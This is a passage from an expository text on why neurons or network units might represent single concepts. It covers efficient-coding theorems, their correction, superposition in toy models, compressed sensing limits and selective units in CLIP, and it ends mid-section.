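Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, considered neurons whose firing rises or falls in proportion to variables in the world. For example, an animal in a square box has east and north coordinates that vary independently from −1 to 1. If a neuron's input is 0.8 times the east coordinate minus 0.6 times the north coordinate, its input is lowest in the northwest corner, at −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4. The neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so it needs a baseline of 1.4 to represent the whole range of its input. Two neurons, one for each coordinate, need baselines of only 0.8 and 0.6.

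Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average squared firing rate. If the coordinates average zero, a neuron's energy equals the variance of its firing rate plus its squared baseline. The mixed neuron has the same variance as the two separate neurons combined, so the difference in energy comes only from the baselines. The mixed neuron's squared baseline is 1.96, compared with a total of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for the separate neurons. The table shows the firing rates if the animal spends equal time in each corner and none elsewhere.

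| Corner | Mixed neuron | East neuron | South neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Southeast | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Southwest | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared rate | 2.96 | 1.28 | 0.72 |

In every corner, the mixed neuron's rate is the sum of the two separate neurons' rates. It uses more energy than the two together only in the southeast, where both separate neurons fire, because the square of a sum of positive rates is larger than the sum of their squares.

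One mixed neuron also carries less information than two separate ones, but adding a second mixed neuron doesn't change the result. If the second neuron's input is 0.6 times east plus 0.8 times north, the two mixed neurons together specify the animal's position, and their squared baselines add up to 3.92. Two separate neurons with weights of 1 have the same total variance, but their squared baselines add up to only 2.

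The first theorem generalises this to any number of independent variables with the same variance and the same symmetric range. The energy of a population is:

energy = (1 + a² / σ²) × C + a² × Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

Here *a* is the largest value a variable can take, σ² is its variance, *C* is the total variance of the firing and M_jk is neuron *j*'s weight on variable *k*. The sum runs over every pair of different variables for each neuron, counting each pair in both orders. If *C* is fixed, only the second term can change, and it is zero exactly when no neuron responds to more than one variable. Fixing *C* prevents the population from saving energy by not firing. But a population that represented only one variable would also reach the minimum.

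The second theorem closes this gap by requiring a linear readout, whose squared weights have a fixed sum, to reconstruct the input exactly. The input mixes the variables, each with the same strength and a direction at right angles to the others. Random mixtures approximately meet this condition when there are many more inputs than variables. Whittington and colleagues proved that the most efficient linear code with no negative firing rates separates the mixed variables, so that each neuron responds to at most one variable and every variable has at least one neuron.

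The theorem doesn't limit how many neurons represent each variable. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the firing rate and half the readout weights, together use the same energy as the original by this measure. But together they fire twice as many spikes, so squared firing rates are only a rough substitute for the energy that real neurons use.

### What the correction changed

The published version of the second theorem was wrong. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, Whittington and colleagues added the assumption that each firing rate is a linear function of the variables. They also fixed the size of the readout weights. The original only required the weights to be finite, so a population could always save energy by halving its rates and doubling the weights. Finally, they allowed rates to be zero, where the original required them to be positive.

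Their counterexample shows why linearity matters. Suppose four neurons represent the animal's position. Each fires in proportion to how far the animal is from the centre in one diagonal direction and is silent when the animal is on the opposite side, so none needs a baseline. If the animal is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, these neurons use half as much energy as the best linear code with the same readout weights, and no other code with those weights uses less. But every neuron responds to a mixture of the east and north coordinates.

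Four neurons for north, east, south and west would use exactly the same energy, because the total depends only on the animal's squared distance from the centre. So in this example, once neurons can split a variable into opposite halves, saving energy no longer favours separate neurons over mixed ones. This is a serious limitation because real neurons can split variables this way, as can rectified linear units (ReLUs), common components of artificial networks that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

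For nonlinear networks, the evidence therefore comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of ReLUs on mixtures of six independent variables, with penalties on activity and weights. The units in every layer separated the variables. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the units in later layers did.

Penalties on activity and weights favour a separate unit for each variable mainly in layers where a linear readout can already recover the variables. A layer that still has to compute something nonlinear, as in the earlier XOR example, can benefit from units that mix variables.

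### Sparsity penalties and categories

A sparsity penalty isn't a substitute for these constraints. Whittington and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute activities, the same kind of penalty used to find edges in natural images, but none of the strengths they tried separated the six variables. Penalising the absolute size of the weights didn't help either.

For example, suppose the animal is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and two units that can have negative activity represent its east and north coordinates. Their absolute activities add up to 1 on average. If the units instead represent the two diagonals, with the same total variance, the average is about 0.94, so the penalty slightly favours units that mix the two coordinates.

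The result reverses if the variables are usually zero. When only one variable is active, with a value of 1, the total activity is 1 in the separate code and 1.41 in the mixed code, where each of the two units has an activity of 0.71. A sparsity penalty can therefore help separate variables that are sparse, but it doesn't generally separate variables that are spread evenly over their range.

Concepts are closer to the sparse case. Whittington and colleagues also proved a theorem about categories. They assume that exactly one category is present at a time, that all categories are equally common, and that a linear readout with weights of a fixed total size has to identify them. They also assume that the target patterns for different categories are equally strong and at right angles to each other. Under these assumptions, each neuron in the most efficient code without negative firing rates responds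 to at most one category.

Efficiency can make one unit stand for one concept because overlapping patterns are harder to read out. Suppose two neurons represent two categories with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). A readout that reports each category needs squared weights that add up to 2. The patterns (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) use the same energy, but their readout needs squared weights that add up to 25.5. Readout is easiest when patterns are at right angles, and patterns without negative rates are at right angles only if they share no active neurons.

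This theorem comes closest to explaining concept cells. The counterexample doesn't apply to it, because any set of responses to the categories is linear when only one category is present at a time. A sparsity penalty also separated the categories in simulations. The theorem requires a neuron only for each category the readout has to output, which fits the cells' bias towards familiar people.

But the theorem also assumes invariance, meaning that a category always evokes the same pattern. It requires at least as many neurons as categories, and it excludes pictures of two people together.

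### Why extremes matter more than independence

Real-world variables are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when separate neurons are still most efficient in a linear network that has to reconstruct the variables. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline only if its lowest possible input occurs, as it does in the northwest corner in the example.

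Suppose a wall closes off the northwest corner and the animal divides its time equally among the other three. The mixed neuron can now lower its baseline by 1.2, so its rates are 0.4, 1.6 and 0, and its average squared rate falls from 2.96 to 0.91. The separate neurons can also save energy by firing for the less common value of each coordinate. A neuron that fires for west is active only in the southwest, and one that fires for north is active only in the northeast. Their average squared rates sum to 0.85 + 0.48 = 1.33, so the mixed neuron now uses less energy.

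If two variables are uncorrelated and centred on zero, a mixed neuron uses less energy when:

(mixed baseline)² < (baseline for variable 1)² + (baseline for variable 2)²

The full condition also includes the correlations between variables. If any mixture saves energy, the best code contains some mixed neurons, and otherwise every neuron represents a single variable. The condition doesn't depend on how heavily the network penalises weights.

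The condition can also be stated geometrically. Each observation is a point in a space with one axis per variable, and a boundary is stretched around all the points. The variables' lowest values and correlations usually define an ellipse, and the best code separates the variables exactly when the boundary encloses that ellipse. If the data include every combination of the variables' highest and lowest values, the boundary always encloses the ellipse, however strongly the variables are correlated.

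Dorrell and colleagues tested this with two datasets that differed by one point. The best code separated the variables when the point was included and mixed them when it was removed. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which codes would be mixed, but a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

One observation can reorganise a whole code because the theory requires perfect reconstruction, so the code has to represent even the rarest combination accurately. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade some accuracy for lower energy use, it ignored very rare points. In a brain that tolerates errors, extreme combinations probably matter only if they are common enough.

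They also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one task, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations were equally common, different hidden units coded region and position. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused the units to mix the two. Adding correlations that made the variables just as statistically dependent, but left the corners in place, caused much less mixing. A network that compressed and reconstructed its input showed the same pattern, as did a model trained on realistic images.

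The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at the points of a hexagonal grid as an animal moves, had conflicting results. In 2019, William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the grids but that the cells still represented only space. That year, Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the grids warped towards rewarded places, so the cells mixed space and reward.

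Whittington and colleagues explained the difference by whether reward was independent of position, but Dorrell and colleagues point out that it wasn't independent in either experiment. Butler's animals sometimes searched for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. In Boccara's experiment, however, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for the day, which ruled out some combinations. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks in simulated rooms, the networks coded space and reward separately until every room had fixed reward locations. This supports the theory, but only by explaining results that were already known.

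The condition suits some concepts better than others. Two actors can appear alone, together or not at all, so every combination occurs. But a picture can't show Jennifer Aniston without showing a woman. Suppose women appear in 10% of pictures and Aniston in 1%, and that cells fire at a rate of 1 when active. A cell for Aniston and a cell for women have a combined average squared rate of 0.11. Replacing the cell for women with one for women other than Aniston reduces this to 0.10. The new cell mixes two variables by the theory's definition, even though "other women" is a clear concept. So whether a cell counts as mixed depends partly on which variables the researcher starts with.

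Overlooking a variable can cause a similar error. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to a mixture of those two. Some reports of mixed selectivity in the brain could have the same explanation, although Dorrell and colleagues accept that many cells do have mixed selectivity.

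### When a neuron's tuning is not arbitrary

Rotating all of a population's responses together makes no difference to the theory of few-shot learning. If every rotation worked equally well, what a single neuron responds to would be arbitrary. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) argues that rotations usually don't work equally well, because firing rates can't be negative. For example, rotating the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and a neuron can't have a firing rate of −0.5.

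A population of neurons can be described by how similar its responses to each pair of stimuli are, measured by multiplying the two responses neuron by neuron and adding the products. Described this way, many efficient coding problems become convex, meaning that a solution that no small change can improve is the best possible one. This result requires more neurons than stimuli. If the neurons' tunings are different enough from each other, every optimal population provably contains the same single-neuron responses.

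This gives researchers a reason to study single neurons, but it doesn't mean that each neuron represents one concept, because a neuron's tuning can be both unique and mixed.

The paper also extends the condition on extremes to variables that reach the network in any linear mixture, even if their directions in the input are not at right angles. If two variables affect the input similarly, the penalty on weights pushes the network to represent them similarly too. This can make a mixed code best where a separate one otherwise would be, or the reverse.

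It also shows that splitting a variable between two neurons, one for high values and one for low values, saves energy if the variable is dense but not if it is sparse. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington use this to explain why the retina splits variables while sparse codes in the cortex don't. Most concepts are absent most of the time, so the counterexample to the 2022 theorem is probably less of a problem for concept cells than for neurons that represent position.

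### Labels that generate sparse variables

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that a network's code must be linear instead of assuming it. Theirs is an identifiability result, which means it proves that the best possible model must recover the true underlying variables, apart from stated ambiguities such as their order and scale.

In their model, each image starts from a label, such as "cat". The label sets the averages of several latent variables, properties the network can't observe directly. Each latent variable follows an exponential distribution, so it is never negative, and large values are rarer than small ones. A fixed transformation then turns the latent variables into an image, and the network learns to predict the label from the image. The transformation can be highly nonlinear, as long as it is continuous and loses no information.

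The table gives an example with two latent variables. The rate is one divided by the average.

| Label | Rate for fur | Rate for feathers | Average fur | Average feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bird | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Soft toy | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rates in each row multiply to 4. Zhou and Klindt require this product to be the same for every label, so that each label leaves the same uncertainty about the latent variables. If the labels are also equally common, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for how strongly an image favours "cat" over "bird":

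log(probability of cat / probability of bird) = 3 × fur − 3 × feathers

A network that predicts labels as well as possible must reproduce these probabilities. It computes the logarithm on the left from a weighted sum of its units' activities, so that sum must be a linear function of fur and feathers. Comparing enough pairs of labels shows that everything the readout uses is a linear function of them. Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.1 shows that if the network has at least as many units as there are latent variables that affect the labels, the units represent linear mixtures of those variables. The units can also contain other signals, possibly nonlinear, as long as the readout ignores them.

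This doesn't make single units selective, because a network with one unit for fur plus feathers and another for fur minus feathers would predict the labels just as well. Theorem 4.3 adds conditions that rule out such mixed units. The units' activity can't be negative, their total variance within labels is fixed, and training selects the solution with the lowest average squared activity. The number of units must also equal the number of latent variables, and the labels must depend on all of them. Each unit then represents one latent variable, multiplied by a positive constant.

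The proof starts from the fact that there are as many units as latent variables, which leaves no spare dimensions for signals that the readout ignores. Each unit's activity is therefore a weighted sum of the latent variables. If a unit had a negative weight on fur, an image with a lot of fur and almost no feathers would make its activity negative, and the same is true of every other latent variable. Since activity cannot be negative, all the weights must be zero or positive.

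Mixing then raises the energy for the same reason as in the box. If fur and feathers both average 1, a unit with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 has an average squared activity of 2.96, compared with 2 for each of two separate units. These figures match the earlier ones because an exponential variable with an average of 1 also has a variance of 1, and the averages take the place of the baselines.

### One unit for each latent variable

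The theorem requires as many units as latent variables, which is very restrictive. With fewer units, the theorem doesn't apply, and Zhou and Klindt analyse that case separately. With more, the units can carry signals that the readout ignores, and the proof no longer rules out nonlinear codes like the one in the counterexample.

A brain is unlikely to meet this requirement, because even one extra copy of a cell would break the equality. Whittington and colleagues allow extra neurons in their second theorem but must assume a linear code. Neither result covers nonlinear neurons with spare capacity, the case that best describes the brain.

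Zhou and Klindt present Theorem 4.3 as a possible explanation for grandmother cells. But their model requires more labels than latent variables, so if each unit represents one latent variable, there can't be a separate unit for every label. In their simulations, networks with five units had to distinguish 100 labels. If "Jennifer Aniston" is a label, the theorem predicts cells for her attributes and a distributed code for her identity. This is closer to the face code Chang and Tsao found in monkeys than to concept cells. The theorem predicts a cell for Aniston only if she is a latent variable herself, so the category theorem of Whittington and colleagues explains concept cells more directly.

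The latent variables are also much less sparse than the responses of concept cells, because an exponential variable is almost never exactly zero.

The simulations support the theorem under its own assumptions. Selectivity is the average correlation between each unit and the latent variable matched to it, so a score of 1 means perfect one-to-one coding. Networks with and without ReLU outputs recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to linear mixing. But in the main comparison, only networks with both exponential latent variables and ReLU outputs became selective, and they did so slowly.

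Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, made selective units form faster and more reliably. Without it, three of ten networks reached a score of 0.90 within a million training updates. With the strongest weight decay, all ten reached it, usually after about 130,000 updates. Zhou and Klindt then changed one assumption at a time, keeping the strongest weight decay except where they removed it.

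| Change | Selectivity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Latent variables correlated at 0.5 within each label | 0.97 |
| Linear outputs instead of ReLUs | 0.97 |
| No weight decay | 0.83 |
| 10% of latent values made negative | 0.77 |
| Labels leave very different amounts of uncertainty | 0.66 |
| 50% of latent values made negative | 0.05 |

Giving the readout a separate constant for each label raised the score for unequal uncertainty from 0.66 to 0.96. Two alternatives to the exponential distribution gave scores of at least 0.98, but a third, the log-normal, gave 0.67.

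Surprisingly, units that could be negative still became selective when training included weight decay, but allowing the latent variables to be negative prevented selectivity. In these small networks, selectivity depended more on non-negative variables than on non-negative units. This is encouraging for concepts, which also seem to be non-negative, since a picture can't contain a negative amount of a person. But these results for five latent variables don't show which solutions a large network would reach.

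### Which conditions modern networks meet

The table summarises the main conditions behind these results. No single theorem requires all of them in this form.

| Condition | Why it matters | Modern networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity can't be negative | Otherwise, rotating the code into mixtures can cost nothing | ReLU hidden layers meet it, but the residual stream doesn't |
| Activity has a cost, and the code can't escape it by shrinking | Otherwise, nothing favours a low baseline | Weight decay meets it only in part |
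| A linear readout can recover the variables | Nonlinear tasks can favour mixed units | Later layers are more likely to meet it |
| The code is linear, or only one category is present at a time | Otherwise, splitting variables into halves can make mixed units equally cheap | ReLU layers don't guarantee it |
| Variables reach their extremes in all combinations, or are exclusive categories | Missing combinations let mixed units use a lower baseline | It depends on the training data |
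| There is at least one unit per variable, or exactly one for Theorem 4.3 | The proofs don't cover networks with too few units | It is doubtful for large language models |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues treat ReLUs and weight decay as the machine-learning counterparts of non-negative firing and efficient synapses. A hidden layer of ReLUs is therefore the most likely place to find selective units. But many recent language models use smooth or gated functions instead of ReLUs, and these can produce negative outputs.

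Weight decay is common in training, but it penalises weights, not activity. In Whittington and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer, units stayed mixed if the researchers removed any one of three constraints: non-negativity, the activity penalty or the weight penalty. Zhou and Klindt obtained selective units with weight decay and no explicit activity penalty, but their latent variables were exponential and non-negative. Weight decay may therefore be enough only for some kinds of data.

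The theorems give no reason to expect selective units in the residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer reads from and adds to. These numbers can be negative, so a mixed unit doesn't need a higher baseline than a selective one. Rotating the stream, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it to match, would also leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A concept could still have its own direction in the stream, but that direction need not line up with a single unit.

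## When there are more concepts than units

A network may have too few units to give each concept its own. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and many more abstract concepts, with a list of at most a few thousand numbers. The theorems that predict selective units don't apply here, because they require at least one unit per variable. But a network can hold more concepts than it has units by storing them in superposition, as overlapping directions.

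### A network that has to compress its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their network receives *n* features, compresses them into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct the original features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here *x* lists the features' strengths and *h* is the compressed version. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that stores one feature, and *b* is a list of constants. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers choose.

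Without the ReLU, the best such network stores the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest. The ReLU makes overlap workable because it removes negative errors. For example, a network could store three features in two dimensions by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. The table shows what this network reconstructs if the constants are zero and each active feature has a strength of 1.

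| Active features | Scores for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect when one feature is active, but two active features weaken each other and three cancel out. Overlapping directions therefore work well only if features rarely occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, it stored only the two most important if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

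The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and always guess the average value of the other, or store both in opposite directions. The second option causes errors only when both features are active. The table gives the average error of each option, multiplied by 1,000, with *b* set to zero for the second option.

| How often each feature is active | Equally important: drop one | Equally important: store both | Second a tenth as important: drop it | Second a tenth as important: store both |
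|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83 | 333 | 8.3 | 183 |
| 50% | 104 | 83 | 10.4 | 46 |
| 10% | 31 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Storing both features becomes better than dropping one when they are active less than 57% of the time if they are equally important, and less than 16% of the time if the second is a tenth as important as the first. The error from dropping a feature is proportional to how often it is active, but the error from storing both falls with the square of that frequency, because it depends on both being active at once.

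Trained networks also switched between these options, and the change looked abrupt. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the constants, and found that part of the transition is gradual. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

### Rare features and mixed units

A network can have mixed selectivity without superposition. If two units each represent one feature, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the network still stores only two features in two dimensions. If a network stores more features than it has units, however, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature.

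The units in the first model have no special status, because rotating *h* changes nothing. To study selectivity, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that its units couldn't be negative. They then trained networks with five of these units to store ten features of decreasing importance.

| How often each feature is active | What the best network stored |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, each with its own unit |
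| 20–50% | Three features with their own units, and three more in the other two units |
| 15% | Two features with their own units, and five more in the other three units |
| 12% | One feature with its own unit, and six more in the other four units |
| 5–8% | Eight features, with every unit mixed |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each represented by a different pair of units |

The last code is sparse and distributed. Five units form ten pairs, one for each feature, so each unit helps represent four features. If each feature is active 4% of the time, independently of the others, each unit has an active feature about 15% of the time. In the first row, a unit with a dedicated feature has that feature active at least 50% of the time. The mixed units are therefore active less often than the selective ones. Rare concepts can make a network's activity sparser and its units less selective at the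 same time.

The theorems in which efficiency favours selective units don't apply to this model, because it has too few units and no penalty on activity. Elhage and colleagues found that penalising the sum of the activities removes superposition, but the network then drops its less important features and reconstructs its input less accurately.

Another weakness of this version of the model is that the added ReLU only restricts how the network can store features and does nothing useful, so the network learns to avoid its effect where possible. The general shift towards mixed units is therefore more likely to apply to other networks than the exact codes in the table.

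### How much overlapping features interfere

The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. Suppose a network stores 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. The overlaps between all the features form a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with 1,000 ones on the diagonal because each feature overlaps completely with itself.

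Because the directions have only 100 dimensions, the matrix has at most 100 eigenvalues that aren't zero, and these must add up to 1,000, the sum of the diagonal. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the 100 eigenvalues all equal 10, which gives 100 × 10² = 10,000. The diagonal supplies 1,000 of this, leaving at least 9,000 for the 999,000 other entries, or about 0.009 each. In general:

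average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m (n − 1))

Liu and colleagues state the bound for the largest overlap, which must be at least the square root of the minimum average squared overlap, or about 0.095 here. Random directions do almost as well as the best possible ones, with an average squared overlap of 0.01.

When several features are active, each adds some interference to the readout of every other feature. If these contributions have random signs and each active feature has a strength of 1, the typical noise is √(0.009k), where k is the number of active features. That is about 0.2 with five active features and 0.7 with 50, compared with a signal of 1 from an active feature.

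Suppose the network uses random directions and counts a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. It would wrongly detect about 13 of the 995 absent features when five are active, and about 230 of the 950 absent features when 50 are active. In the earlier theory of high-dimensional brains, a neuron with 100 inputs could ignore more than 10^21 random stimuli, but those stimuli arrived one at a time.

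Interference also makes a network easier to fool, because someone can change the readout of one feature by slightly changing many others. The toy model's vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

When a network with *m* dimensions stores many more than *m* features, the squared overlap is close to 1/*m*, so doubling *m* halves it. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why wider language models make better predictions. They trained a version of the toy model on features whose frequencies varied, and used weight decay to control superposition. With strong decay, the network stored only the common features, and its error came from the ones it dropped. With negative decay, which keeps every feature's direction close to length one, it stored all the features, and its error came from interference.

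The two kinds of network improve at different rates as they get wider. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.2, where rank 1 is the most common, doubling the width reduces the error by only about 13% in a network that stores one feature per dimension, but by roughly half in one that stores every feature in superposition. The halving holds for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models also show strong superposition and that their loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the toy model leaves out the transformer layers, which could also affect how performance depends on size.

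### Recovering features from mixed activity

A readout that scores each feature separately doesn't use all the information in the compressed activity. The theory of compressed sensing shows that, if few features are active, an algorithm that considers them together can often recover all of them exactly. It looks for the smallest set of features that explains the activity, much as inference in sparse coding subtracts what other units already explain. For a vector with *n* entries, of which at most *k* are not zero, recovery in the usual settings requires:

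m ≥ constant × k × ln(n / k)

The constant depends on the method and the directions. If it were 1, recovering five active features out of 1,000 would take at least 26 dimensions, and recovering 50 would take at least 150. So 100 dimensions might be enough for five active features but not for 50.

In the toy model, a feature's chance *p* of being active is fixed, so *k* grows in proportion to *n*. With a constant of 1, the limit is about 1 / (p × ln(1/p)) features per dimension. This is about 4 if each feature is active 10% of the time, 22 at 1% and 145 at 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues treat this kind of limit as an upper bound on superposition, because one network layer is a much weaker decoder than the algorithms used in compressed sensing.

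Zhou and Klindt connect compressed sensing to networks that learn to predict labels. The labels may depend on only some combinations of the latent variables. The number of independent combinations that affect the labels is the number of label-relevant dimensions.

Their Theorem 4.4 assumes that the network has at least that many units, that at most *k* latent variables are active at once, and that no combination of 2*k* or fewer latent variables cancels out in the label-relevant dimensions. Two patterns with *k* active variables each differ in at most 2*k* variables, so different patterns always produce different activity. The theorem shows that the trained network preserves this property, so an algorithm can recover every latent variable from the network's mixed units, even if there are more variables than units.

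For example, they trained networks with eight units on 16 latent variables that affected the labels through eight combinations. A sparse decoder recovered all 16 variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. An ordinary linear decoder explained only about half their variation, because eight numbers can't linearly determine 16.

By Theorem 4.2, when a network has fewer units than there are label-relevant dimensions, the best code is nonlinear except in special cases. That is, the units' activities are not weighted sums of the latent variables. A linear code with too few units gives the same activity all along some line in the space of latent variables, even though the correct label probabilities change along that line. The network then makes the same predictions at every point on the line, and these can't be the best for all of them, so a nonlinear code that varies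 along the line can do better.

In a test with eight label-relevant dimensions, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one whenever the network had fewer than eight units. With eight or more, both predicted them almost perfectly. The toy model couldn't show this because its compression step is always linear. Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks tend not to use nonlinear codes, since the next layer can't decode them in one step, but they left the question open.

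The two theorems are consistent because each compares the number of units with a different quantity. Theorem 4.4 allows fewer units than latent variables, but not fewer than label-relevant dimensions. The table adds Theorem 4.3 for comparison.

| Latent variables | Label-relevant dimensions | Units | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 6 | Generically nonlinear (Theorem 4.2) |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | Linear mixtures, from which a decoder can recover sparse variables (Theorem 4.4) |
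| 16 | 16 | 16 | One unit per variable, if activity is non-negative and has a cost (Theorem 4.3) |

The theorems also assume different data. The proof of Theorem 4.2 needs latent variables that can all vary at once, while Theorem 4.4 allows only a few to be active at a time. So neither covers strictly sparse variables in a network with fewer units than label-relevant dimensions. Large language models may be in this situation, since the probabilities of 50,000 tokens could depend on more dimensions than the model has units.

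Theorem 4.4 also doesn't guarantee that researchers can find the latent variables from the activity without knowing the variables' directions. When Zhou and Klindt tried this, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time, and lower when more were active. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders and similar methods can reconstruct activity almost perfectly without finding any of the true features.

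### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to use the features it stores. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU units to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be positive or negative. Without superposition, each feature needs two units, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 units can handle only 20 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every unit served a single feature. As features became rarer, some units began to mix several of them, starting with the less important ones. At 0.1%, every unit was highly mixed.

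Some units handled two features with unequal weights. For example, a unit might receive feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −0.5, and send its activity to A's output with a weight of 0.5 and to B's with a weight of 2. If B is −1, the unit's activity is 0.5, which correctly adds 1 to B's output but also adds 0.25 to A's. If A is 1, the activity is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second unit then inhibits B's output strongly enough to make it negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

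This shows that computation in superposition is possible, but absolute value is a simple task that treats each feature separately. Counting weights gives a more general limit, much as counting synapses does for memory. Suppose a layer receives *n* features in fixed directions and must pass each one on in the direction assigned to another, following an arbitrary list. There are n! such lists, so the weights must be able to hold log2(n!) bits, or about n × log2(n/e). A layer with *m* inputs and *m* outputs has m² weights. If each weight reliably holds *b* bits, then:

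m ≥ √(n × log2(n/e) / b)

The table compares this limit, at eight bits per weight, with the compressed sensing limit for 50 active features, again assuming a constant of 1.

| Features | Dimensions needed to store them | Units needed to reroute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 33 |
| 1 million | 500 | 1,500 |
| 100 million | 730 | 17,700 |

The number of dimensions needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number of units needed for rerouting grows slightly faster than the square root, so with enough features, computation is the tighter limit. These are minimums, and no method is guaranteed to reach them. They also depend on the task, since a layer that follows a simple rule for all the features could need far fewer weights. But even the number needed for rerouting is far below one unit per feature, so the need to compute doesn't by itself force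 a network to use dedicated units.

### When dedicated cells are worth having

An ordinary artificial network does the same arithmetic whether a unit is active or silent, so *r*, the ratio from the earlier energy argument of an active unit's energy use to a silent one's, is 1. Extra units therefore use a lot of energy even if they are rarely active, which favours superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a system in which only active units use compute. In such a system, ten dedicated units could replace one unit that responds to ten features. Together they would be active about as much as the single unit, but they would distinguish the features. Preliminary calculations suggest that superposition isn't optimal in this case. Mixture-of-experts networks partly work this way, because they use only some blocks of units for each input, so they should have less superposition.

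Brains are between these extremes. Suppose a neuron responds to ten concepts, each present 0.25% of the time and never together. With an *r* of 35, as estimated for the Jennifer Aniston cell, ten dedicated neurons would use almost six times as much energy as the one mixed neuron. But, as with grandmother cells, there is no extra energy use if the brain needs the neurons anyway. The theory therefore favours dedicated cells where neurons are plentiful and activity uses a lot of energy.

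The medial temporal lobe seems to have plenty of neurons, about 50,000 per concept if a person has 20,000 concepts and 1,000 per concept if they have a million. So a shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain why many concept cells respond to more than one thing.

The toy model and the brain also differ in which concepts share units. When the toy model has enough room, features that often occur together get directions at right angles, while features that never occur together get opposite ones. Concept cells do nearly the reverse, since associated concepts share more cells than unrelated ones. When the toy model runs out of room, it does give features that occur together adjacent directions, but it has no task that rewards recalling one feature from another. In the hippocampus, sharing probably serves more to link memories than to save neurons.

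Superposition is more likely to help where the brain has few connections. Elhage and colleagues mention a hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to send along a few long-distance axons. If so, neurons that send signals between areas should be more mixed than those that signal only within one. But judging by the absolute-value network, a receiving area could also compute with a moderately compressed code, without first unpacking it into dedicated cells.

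## What trained networks show

A trained network can have selective units, sparse activity or sparse features without the other two, so each needs its own evidence. In the toy models of superposition, for instance, mixed units were active less often than selective ones.

### Selective units in CLIP

Some units in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI announced in 2021 and trained to match images with text, closely resemble concept cells. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, to the printed word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or as a drawing. To study each unit, the researchers adjusted an image until it activated the unit as strongly as possible, and they searched a large set of images for the ones that activated it most. They found most of the units in one version of CLIP easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions,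 animals or famous people, as cells in the medial temporal lobe do.

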